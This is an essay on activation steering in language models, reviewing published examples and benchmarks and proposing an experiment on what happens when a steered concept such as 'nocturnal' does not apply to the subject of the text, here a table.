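The clearest cases of recategorisation are steered models' answers about themselves. When asked "what is your physical form?", Claude normally answers that it has none. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model answered as if it were the bridge, accepting the question's premise that Claude has a physical form. A model steered toward "nocturnal" might similarly accept that a table has habits.

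The question, however, can be answered with a physical object, and a vector for a physical object can supply one. The prompt "The oak table stands by the window and" has already named its object, and "nocturnal" is a property, so the model would have to change what the text is about. Another of Anthropic's examples is even less like the table prompt, because the user asked what the model imagined it looked like, which invites make-believe.

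When asked for a love story, the same model wrote about a car that longs to cross "its beloved bridge on a foggy day". A love story needs a character in love, and the model gave that role to the car. The steered concept stayed in its usual category, as a bridge, and the story changed to include it. A "nocturnal" vector could have a similar effect on a table if the prompt asked for a bedtime story, but the effect would then come partly from the prompt.

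The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's steered model to name a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", which it called fitting for the pelican "with its striking orange color". The model seems to have transferred the bridge's color to the bird, although the phrase could also describe the bridge. This is the closest example of steering that gives a foreign property to a subject the user chose. But a pelican could be orange, so the description is at worst false, not meaningless.

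All these answers came from very strong steering. According to Louapre, Anthropic set features to five to ten times the highest value observed in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature's strongest activity is almost always on mentions of the bridge, while weaker activity also occurs on similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text on which the feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge. Weaker steering might therefore have produced other monuments, or nothing recognisable, instead of the bridge.

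Anthropic also used a different operation from the addition described so far. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value c, whatever its value was before:

h ← h + (c − f(h)) d

Here d is the feature's direction and f(h) is its current value. Clamping adds the full amount on a text unrelated to the concept, where f(h) is normally zero, and less on a text about the concept, where f(h) is already positive. In Llama, for example, the highest value observed for the Eiffel Tower feature was 4.77. Clamping it to 8.5 would add 3.73 to a text at that value and 8.5 to a text about furniture. Clamping therefore changes the activation most where the concept is absent, which is the opposite of what a topic gate does. In Louapre's tests, clamping made the tower appear more often than addition did, with no loss of fluency.

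The closest example to a remark on the mismatch is that Llama sometimes took back what it had written, as in "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." Louapre suggests that other features may suppress one that is too active, but has not tested this. A simpler explanation is that the model was reacting to its own words. The first sentence was already part of the text when it wrote the second, and a chatbot's training would make it likely to deny being a tower. Similarly, if a steered model called a table nocturnal and then took it back, this would not necessarily mean that it had detected anything wrong with the vector.

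### When the predicate changes

A 2023 experiment in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* gives an example of reinterpretation. The vector was the difference between "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and "I talk about people getting hurt", with a coefficient of 4. The prompt describes a rock hurtling toward a child who cannot get out of the way, and stops at "and so sadly the rock". The unsteered model wrote that the rock hit the boy in the head, while the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about" and continued with a story about a family secret.

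The vector was for avoiding a subject of conversation, which speakers can do but a rock cannot. The completion made "never talk about" fit the noun in the prompt by treating the rock as a subject that people avoid. Turning "nocturnal" into "used at night" would take a similar change. But this is a single completion, and the researchers published the most striking of the first three for each prompt. The words "talk about" were also in both sentences used to make the vector, so they may have carried over into the output, with the passive voice as the only grammatical way to continue.

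In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered models toward figures of speech. Their metaphor vector was the mean activation on metaphors minus the mean activation on literal image captions. They asked four models to continue other literal captions and added the vector at every token of the prompt, scaled to a reference size for activations at the steered layer. In English, steering raised the share of Qwen3 8B's continuations that contained a metaphor from 35.2 to 64.8 per cent.

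One of the captions describes a house interior with a plush chair and a kitchen table. Without steering, the model continued with natural light and sleek countertops. When steered with a vector made from German metaphors, it wrote that the kitchen becomes "the heart of the home". This is a familiar metaphor that suits the scene, so a steered model can describe a room figuratively and still make sense.

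The metaphor vector let the model choose a figure of speech that suited a kitchen. A "nocturnal" vector would supply the predicate, and the model would have to find a sense of "nocturnal" that suited a table. This is probably harder, because English has no stock phrase about nocturnal furniture.

Strong steering in any direction might make text stranger, and a judge could mistake strangeness for metaphor. Liu and colleagues therefore also steered with random vectors, which usually left the share of figurative continuations close to the unsteered level. In English, Qwen3 8B's average over four figures of speech was 10.2 per cent unsteered, 13.8 per cent with random vectors and 21.9 per cent with the real ones. If a "nocturnal" vector made descriptions of tables much more metaphorical, disturbance alone would probably not explain it. However, the real vectors did make continuations less coherent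 on average.

### A score that rewards intrusion

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the largest collection of mismatched concepts and prompts. Other researchers rejected its concepts as too specific for many prompts. The benchmark pairs each of 500 concepts, taken from a list of sparse-autoencoder feature descriptions, with ten instructions drawn at random from AlpacaEval, a general set of chatbot requests. The draw did not depend on the concept, so in many of the 5,000 pairs the concept and instruction must have been unrelated.

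AxBench steered two Gemma 2 models with each concept at 14 strengths and generated answers of up to 128 tokens to each instruction. A language model gave each answer three scores, using the scheme that Louapre later adopted, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. For each concept, five of the ten instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. Steering with difference-of-means vectors scored 0.239 on average, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

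Suppose the concept is "nocturnal" and the instruction is "How should I clean an oak table?" A steered model might give any of these answers:

- Sensible advice with nothing nocturnal in it gets 0 for the concept and therefore 0 overall, the same as gibberish.
- Sensible advice followed by a remark about owls could get 2 for everything, or 1.5 overall if the judge finds the owls awkward and gives 1 for the concept.
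- Advice to polish the table before it wakes at dusk could get the same scores, unless the judge marks it down for not being useful.
- Advice to clean the table in the evening, when the last guests have left, could get the same scores too, although here the concept has a fitting use.

The overall score therefore rewards intrusion and cannot reliably distinguish it from a fitting use of the concept. The judge's instructions make this worse. In Louapre's version, which is very similar to the one in AxBench, the judge must ignore "grammar or logical coherence" when rating the concept. It can give 1 point where the concept is awkward and 2 where it is more natural, but an owl can appear naturally in an answer to which it is irrelevant. Louapre also found that the judge sometimes gave no credit for associations such as Paris or a large metal structure, so it might rate a text full of lamps and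 moonlight as showing no effect.

The choice of strength adds a further bias. An answer that steering leaves unchanged scores zero, so the procedure favours a strength at which the concept appears somehow. If the right response to an inapplicable concept is to ignore it, AxBench counts the right response as a failure. That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures how well people can put a chosen concept into a text, but Wu and colleagues' low averages could include many answers in which the model rightly left the concept out.

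### A change of topic without a misfit

Steering can change the topic of a text even when the concept fits. Almost any English sentence with a verb has a tense, so tense applies to almost any text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* tests vectors for the past, present and future on models asked to write any sentence. Llama 3.1 8B produced the intended tense in 94 per cent of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 96 per cent.

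The content often changed as well. Without steering, Llama wrote one sentence about the sun setting over the ocean. With the present-tense vector, it wrote about a 25-year-old woman who is a vegetarian, though "The sun is setting" would also have been in the present tense. With the past-tense vector, it responded to another prompt with "The sun was shining brightly on the day of the wedding", although no vector for weddings had been added. The vectors evidently made certain topics more likely, along with the tense, perhaps because sentences that begin with "I am" are common in the present.

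If a "nocturnal" vector made the model stop writing about furniture, we would therefore need the comparison with texts about birds here too. The amount of drift also depends on the task. BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts and is close to 1 when they match. Between steered and unsteered outputs, it averaged 0.56 when the models could write anything, 0.69 when they had to repeat a sentence and 0.77 when they had to change its tense. A detailed catalogue entry would probably keep the model writing about the table better than a single opening clause would.

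The effect of steering also depends on where the experimenter adds the vector, even when the concept applies to the text. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while the researchers steered it toward the past tense. Adding the vector at the generated token just before the verb gave "It was snowing", while adding it at the verb itself had no effect. Adding it at the final token throughout the generation changed the topic, giving a sentence that began "It was a day".

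A shopping list, for example, would be truly out of domain for tense because it has no verbs to put in the past. The tests included no input of this kind. All the tasks called for full sentences, and the researchers counted any output without a verb as degenerate.

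## How the effect could be measured

None of the demonstrations with weddings, bridges and towers compared a vector's effect on texts where its concept applies with its effect on texts where it doesn't. An experiment on the oak table needs that comparison, and it also needs to separate changes in the steered attribute from changes in everything else. Interpretability researchers have built benchmarks that measure this separation, but only for attributes that apply.

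### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a single attribute of an entity. Its data cover five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and physical objects. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and takes the part of the activation at "Tokyo" that supposedly holds the continent. The experimenter then copies that part into the model while it reads "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If the experimenter copies the same part in while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

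The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The Iso score (for "isolation") is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is the average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B, in per cent. A subspace is a set of directions in the activations, which the method learns from examples.

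| What the experimenter copies | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace trained to raise Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace trained to raise Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Copying nothing would score about 50, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 100, because the test uses prompts that the model already answers correctly. The sparse-autoencoder features therefore did no better than leaving the model unchanged. No supervised method separated certain pairs of attributes, such as country and language, although language and continent could be separated.

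Later benchmarks have kept the same basic test. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoders, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of methods. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares the MIB scores with those of random subspaces of the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, the best method averaged 75 per cent over all layers for continent, 57 for country and 62 for language. The random subspaces scored 61, 50 and 55, so the best method beat them by only 7 points for country. The random score for continent is probably above 50 because many pairs of cities share a continent, and an unchanged answer then counts as correct.

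Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, come closer to the question about the table because they try to change the model's information about what kind of thing an entity is. For example, after the change, the model should continue "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but should still continue "Amsterdam belongs to the country of" with "Netherlands". In the best result for Qwen3 8B, the type changed as intended in 58 per cent of cases (the Cause score), and other information stayed the same in 76 per cent (the Iso score). They conclude that either the model's information about types is only partly separate from its other information, or the methods are too imprecise to separate them.

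Some of the lost Iso points may have another explanation. Countries don't normally belong to countries, so a model that fully accepted that Amsterdam was a country might have good reason to stop answering "Netherlands". The benchmark would count this as a failure, although it would be consistent with the change. For the table, too, an experimenter needs to find out whether other answers changed at random or to fit a new category.

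RAVEL tests each kind of entity only on attributes that every entity of that kind has, so it does not test what happens outside a domain. The experiment proposed below would test this.

### Crossing attributes with domains

The experiment needs at least three attributes with separate domains: nocturnal or diurnal for animals, upholstered or bare for furniture, and prime or composite for numbers. The experimenter makes a vector for each attribute from texts about its own domain, then steers the model with each vector on the same new texts about all three domains. This gives nine combinations of vector and domain, and the concept applies in three of them.

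Suppose M is some measure of the effect, such as the loss of coherence. For attribute a and texts about domain d, a simple model is

M(a, d) = μ + vₐ + t_d + δ x(a, d)

where μ is the overall level, vₐ is the strength of the vector, t_d is the fragility of the texts, and x is 0 inside the attribute's domain and 1 outside it. The experimenter wants to know δ, the effect of the concept not applying. Each vector accounts for a third of the combinations inside a domain and a third of those outside, and so does each set of texts. The difference between the two averages is therefore δ, even if texts about numbers are easily disrupted or the "nocturnal" vector is unusually strong. The calculation does assume that these effects add up. If a strong vector does disproportionate damage to fragile texts, the model needs another term.

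Forty things in each domain, with five openings for each, would give 600 texts. The openings should be as similar as possible across domains, for instance "Next to the oak table stood a" and "Next to the number 17 stood a", and none should suggest a fairy tale. Testing whether the results hold for concepts in general would require more attributes, because more texts would only make the results for these three more precise. Pairing objects from one of Xiong's tables with attributes from another could supply candidates. The tables cover animals, plants, food, events and cognition.

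A fourth attribute, black or white, would help separate out-of-domain from out-of-distribution inputs. The experimenter makes this vector only from texts about animals, then uses it on furniture and numbers. Furniture differs as much from these texts as it does from the source texts for the "nocturnal" vector, but a table can be black and can't be nocturnal. If both vectors fail on furniture in the same way, the cause is probably the unfamiliar subject matter rather than the concept failing to apply.

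### Asking people where each concept applies

Before any steering, people should rate every pairing of a thing and an attribute, including borderline ones such as "nocturnal" with a robot vacuum cleaner or a night-blooming flower. Asking how likely the thing is to be nocturnal would not work, because people in the study by Hu and colleagues gave impossible and inconceivable events almost the same likelihood ratings.

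A better method uses the way negation works. Raters see either "The table is nocturnal" or "The table is not nocturnal", with the instruction to take it literally, and rate how natural it would be as a sincere statement from 0 to 1. The applicability of the concept is then

applicability = max(rating of the statement, rating of its negation)

Calling an owl nocturnal sounds natural, and so does saying that a robin or an animal active at twilight is not nocturnal, so all three should get high values. Neither statement should sound natural for a table. Some raters may accept the negative statement, meaning "Of course it's not nocturnal, it's a table", so other raters should say directly whether it makes sense to ask if the thing is nocturnal.

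The main comparison would use only clear cases, perhaps those with applicability ratings above 0.8 or below 0.2. The borderline cases could show whether the effect of steering changes gradually with applicability or drops suddenly. The ratings would also reveal ambiguous words. A table can be "composite" if its top is made of composite wood, and a restaurant can have a "prime" table by the window, so furniture is not clearly outside the domain of either word.

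### Checking that the vectors work

Each vector must first work on new texts about its own domain. The experimenter might require it to triple the within-domain odds on average and to move them in the right direction on at least four out of five texts, without making the text noticeably less coherent. The experimenter then uses the layer and coefficient that meet this standard for the other domains, excludes attributes whose vectors fail, and reports the exclusions.

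Steering with a vector for prime or composite may well fail. In Billa's tests on Gemma 2 2B, a vector for even or odd raised the target's probability by at most 0.6 percentage points, far less than the vector for metal or wood did. The logit lens had found the right answer for about a quarter of the prompts, so the model did not simply lack the concept. But when Billa applied the model's readout step to the vector, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". Singular or plural, which gained 5.0 points, might be a better choice than prime or composite. It applies to words, so "The table is plural" is a category mistake when the text is about furniture.

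A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. Billa's classifiers separated the target prompts from the others with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The model should also have at least 2 billion parameters, because one of the measures below uses a vector for "inconceivable", and smaller models gave unreliable vectors for it.

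### Controls

The controls use the same texts, layer and tokens as the "nocturnal" vector.

| Control | How to make it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Draw a random direction and give it the same length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Category vector | Subtract texts about other things from texts about animals | The effect comes from a general push toward animals |
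| "Night" vector | Subtract sentences with "day" from the same sentences with "night" | The effect comes from associations with the word |
| Reversed vector | Use a negative coefficient | The effect has nothing to do with nocturnal as opposed to diurnal |
| Stated attribute | Put "The table is nocturnal" in the prompt and do not steer | The model responds to steering just as it does to a statement |

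The experimenter should use many random vectors as controls, because vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) splits vectors for truthfulness into two parts. One part contributed little to the steering but caused 63 per cent of the loss in general performance. When the researchers scaled it up to the other part's length, it steered about as well but did much more damage. For a stricter control, the experimenter should also shuffle the owl and robin texts between the two sides of the contrast, subtract one new average from the other, and scale the result to the original vector's length. The resulting vector lies in a direction along which texts about animals actually vary, but it has no systematic connection with being nocturnal.

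The reversed vector makes it possible to split any effect into two parts. If M(α) is a measure at coefficient α, then

part that depends on the pole = ½ [M(α) − M(−α)]

part common to both poles = ½ [M(α) + M(−α)] − M(0)

Suppose the "nocturnal" vector adds owls to the text about the table and the reversed vector adds robins. The presence of extra animals then belongs to the common part of the effect, and the choice between owls and robins belongs to the part that depends on the pole. The experimenter must also test the reversed vector on text about animals to confirm that it favours diurnal ones, because *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in attention head outputs that line up with examples of a concept, though adding them suppresses it.

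### Changes in the next word

After "Next to the oak table stood a", the experimenter records the probability of every possible next word, with and without steering. Let P₀ be the unsteered probabilities and Pα the steered ones. Two of the measures are differences in log-odds:

within-domain change = log [Pα(nocturnal animal) / Pα(diurnal animal)] − log [P₀(nocturnal animal) / P₀(diurnal animal)]

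domain change = log [Pα(animal) / (1 − Pα(animal))] − log [P₀(animal) / (1 − P₀(animal))]

Here "animal" stands for all the words on a list of animals drawn up in advance. To measure the effect on all other words, remove the animals and rescale what is left so that it adds up to 1:

R(w) = P(w) / (1 − P(animal))

drift = ½ Σ |Rα(w) − R₀(w)|

Drift is 0 if the other words keep their relative probabilities and 1 if the steered and unsteered models favour entirely different words. The three invented vectors from the example with four possible next words show why all three measures are necessary:

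| | Vector A | Vector B | Vector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-domain change | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Domain change | 1.3 | 7.3 | 0.06 |
| Drift | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

A single Kullback–Leibler divergence, such as the one Billa measured on unrelated prompts, would combine all of these changes.

Muratore and Mathis also separate the total probability of a chosen list of answers from how that probability is divided among them, and their results show that the division alone can be misleading. They steered whether Gemma 2 2B carried a ten in sums such as 47 + 28, where the listed answers were 75 and 65. One version of their method, which ignored the total probability during training, produced the requested answer in 93.2 per cent of cases when they compared only the two listed answers, but in 63.7 per cent when the model could write anything. Much of the probability had moved to answers that were not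 on the list.

### Reading and questioning the text

Next-word probabilities cannot distinguish a table that sleeps from one that people use at night. For this the experimenter needs longer continuations, perhaps 20 for each text and vector, and people to read them. The readers should see the opening but not know which vector, if any, produced the rest. They should receive a mixture of steered, unsteered and control texts, and answer these questions about each one:

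1. Does the continuation contain anything nocturnal or connected with the night?
2. If so, does it describe the table, something else in the scene, or only the atmosphere?
3. If it describes the table, does the table have habits of its own, do people use it at night, or does neither reading make sense?

The answers, with separate marks for incoherence and for remarks on the mismatch, place the text among the seven outcomes. Two people should code each text independently. Their agreement is

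κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If κ is low for the distinction between a living table and a busy one, the experimenter should combine those codes.

Follow-up questions can help with ambiguous texts such as "The table comes alive at night". The experimenter stops steering, gives the model the finished text and asks, "Is the table alive?" and "Is the table lifeless?" A score for recategorisation is

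F = ½ [P(yes | "alive?") + P(no | "lifeless?")]

minus the same quantity for an unsteered continuation. Asking both questions prevents a general preference for "yes" from raising the score. "Do people use the table mainly at night?" would test for coercion in the same way. The model must process the text again from the beginning. Models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these would carry the steering into the answers.

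The "inconceivable" direction from *Is This Just Fantasy?* provides a further measure. This direction, u, separates inconceivable events from impossible ones. The experimenter runs the unsteered model on the finished sentence, takes the activation h at the final full stop, and computes h · u / ‖u‖. Taking h from the steered model would add α v · u / ‖u‖ to the score at the steered layer, whatever the sentence was about. Because u may partly measure how abstract a sentence is, the experimenter should first test it on familiar words and leave it out if it does not give "The table is nocturnal" a higher value than "The robin is nocturnal".

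### Negations, questions and conditionals

To adapt the linguists' tests for presupposition, the experimenter can add the vector while the model reads different kinds of sentence and measure the probability of the next word:

- Statement: "The table is"
- Negation: "The table is not"
- Question: "Is the table"
- Conditional: "If tables had daily rhythms, this one would be"

For each sentence, the experimenter measures how steering changes the log-odds of "nocturnal" against "diurnal", and of both words together against ordinary adjectives for furniture, such as "sturdy". Sentences about birds serve as the comparison, because conditionals and questions may respond differently to steering regardless of their subject.

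If the later layers weaken the vector because tables have no daily rhythm, steering should barely change the odds of "nocturnal" against "diurnal" in the statement, the negation and the question. It should change them about as much as it does for birds in the conditional, which grants the presupposition. If steering instead makes the model treat the table as having a daily rhythm, both words should become more likely relative to "sturdy" in the first three sentences, even with the reversed vector. This increase should be smaller in the conditional, where both words already fit.

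A vector that only favours the word "nocturnal" should raise the word's probability about equally in all four, including after "not". If steering made the model treat the table as nocturnal, the word should become more likely after "The table is" and less likely after "The table is not".

This test works only when the experimenter steers before the last layer, because steering at the last layer would change the odds of "nocturnal" against "diurnal" by the same factor in every sentence.

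### What each hypothesis predicts

Five hypotheses cover most of the ways the vector could affect what the model writes about the table. The vector could be inert, or associative, adding only words related to the night. It could be accommodating, so that the model gives the table a daily rhythm, or coercing, so that "nocturnal" takes on a sense that fits tables. It could also be disruptive and only make the text worse.

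| Hypothesis | Domain probability | Drift | Commonest outcome | "Is the table alive?" | Effect of granting a daily rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Hardly changes | No more than with random vectors | No visible change | No | The vector may start to work |
| Associative | Rises if the associations include animals | Toward the same words as with the "night" vector | Associated words or intrusion | No | Little difference |
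| Accommodating | May rise | Toward words for waking and sleeping | Recategorised subject | Yes | Little difference, as the model already assumes one |
| Coercing | Hardly changes | Toward words for use at night | Reinterpreted predicate | No | The table may become a living thing instead |
| Disruptive | Unpredictable | Larger than for animals at the same coefficient | Breakdown | Unpredictable | The text stays incoherent |

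The table omits the within-domain odds because they hardly distinguish the hypotheses. A vector can leave the text unchanged because the later layers cancel it, and then the odds of "owl" against "robin" also stay the same. It can also leave the text unchanged while multiplying those odds, as vector A does, if both words remain too improbable to appear. A reader would call the vector inert in either case, but only the first would suggest that the model responds to the concept not applying.

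Steering with the reversed vector helps to distinguish accommodation and coercion from association. If the nocturnal vector produces a table that sleeps by day, the reversed vector should produce one that sleeps at night. Similarly, a table for late suppers should become one for breakfast. If both vectors produce the same moonlit room, the effect does not depend on the contrast between nocturnal and diurnal.

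The answer may differ between attributes. A table in a story can easily have habits, but the number 17 is harder to imagine as upholstered, so accommodation might be common for furniture and rare for numbers. The experimenter should report all six combinations outside the domains, not only their average.

### An average that hides two groups

Even within one combination, an average can be misleading. Suppose the experimenter uses the "nocturnal" vector on 40 texts about furniture and then measures the log-odds of "at night" against "during the day" after "People mostly use it". All the numbers in this table are invented:

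| Texts | Mean change with "nocturnal" vector | Standard deviation | Mean change with random vectors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 about tables and chairs | +1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 about beds and cots | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| All 40 | +0.05 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The vector roughly tripled the odds of night use for tables and chairs and cut them to a third for beds and cots. These shifts nearly cancel, so the average is only +0.05, with a standard error of about 0.19, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This could happen if the model took "nocturnal" to describe the people who use the furniture, since they would sit at a table at night but sleep in a bed by day.

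The larger standard deviation reveals the problem even before anyone thinks of separating the beds. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a pair of scores that do something similar for all output words at once. If Δᵢ is the change in the logits for text i and Δ̄ is the average change, then

signed stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

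If the only changes were those in the example, and every table moved one way and every bed the other, the signed score would be 0 and the absolute score 1. But real changes involve thousands of words, and when two groups nearly cancel, Δ̄ may be mostly noise and both scores may be low. The direction in which the Δᵢ vary most would be a safer reference than their average. However the groups are found, the experimenter should confirm them on new pieces of furniture, since almost any 40 texts can be divided into groups that seem to differ.

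### What could go wrong

The same coefficient may push harder on one text than on another, as Braun suggests, and this difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the domain. The experimenter should therefore test a range of coefficients and plot each measure against the coefficient, for texts inside and outside the domain. Comparing texts with equal drift would also help, but it should not be the only comparison. If a concept causes more drift where it does not apply, matching the texts on drift would hide the effect that the disruptive hypothesis predicts.

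Another solution takes the strength of the push from real texts. Mueller and colleagues point out that copying values from another input sets a component only to values that it would actually take. One could apply this idea to the "nocturnal" direction by giving the table the value that an owl has:

h_table ← h_table + [(h_owl − h_table) · v / ‖v‖²] v

The push then depends on how far the table's activation is from the owl's along v. The result may still be a combination that no text produces, because the rest of the activation still represents a table.

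Paying people to read every continuation would be expensive, so an experimenter might use a language model as a judge for most of the coding. The judge in AxBench could give full marks to an answer that mentions an owl irrelevantly, so the experimenter should first test any judge on texts with known answers, including ordinary descriptions of tables with a sentence about an owl pasted in. The judge should code these as intrusions and match the human coders on a random sample of the real texts. It is more likely to do so if it is given the same questions as the human coders and isn't asked for a "nocturnal" score.

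Contaminated contrast pairs are harder to detect, because a vector with a hidden preference for lamps or mammals may still pass every test on animals. One check is to make two vectors from entirely different animals, such as owls and robins for one and bats and squirrels for the other. If one puts lamps beside the table and the other doesn't, the lamps probably come from the source texts. The experimenter can also remove whatever a vector shares with the "night" vector n:

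v′ = v − [(v · n) / (n · n)] n

If v′ still separates owls from robins but no longer darkens the room with the table, the darkness came from the shared part. If v′ also stops working on animals, the result is inconclusive. Being nocturnal is connected to the night, so the subtraction may have removed part of the concept itself.
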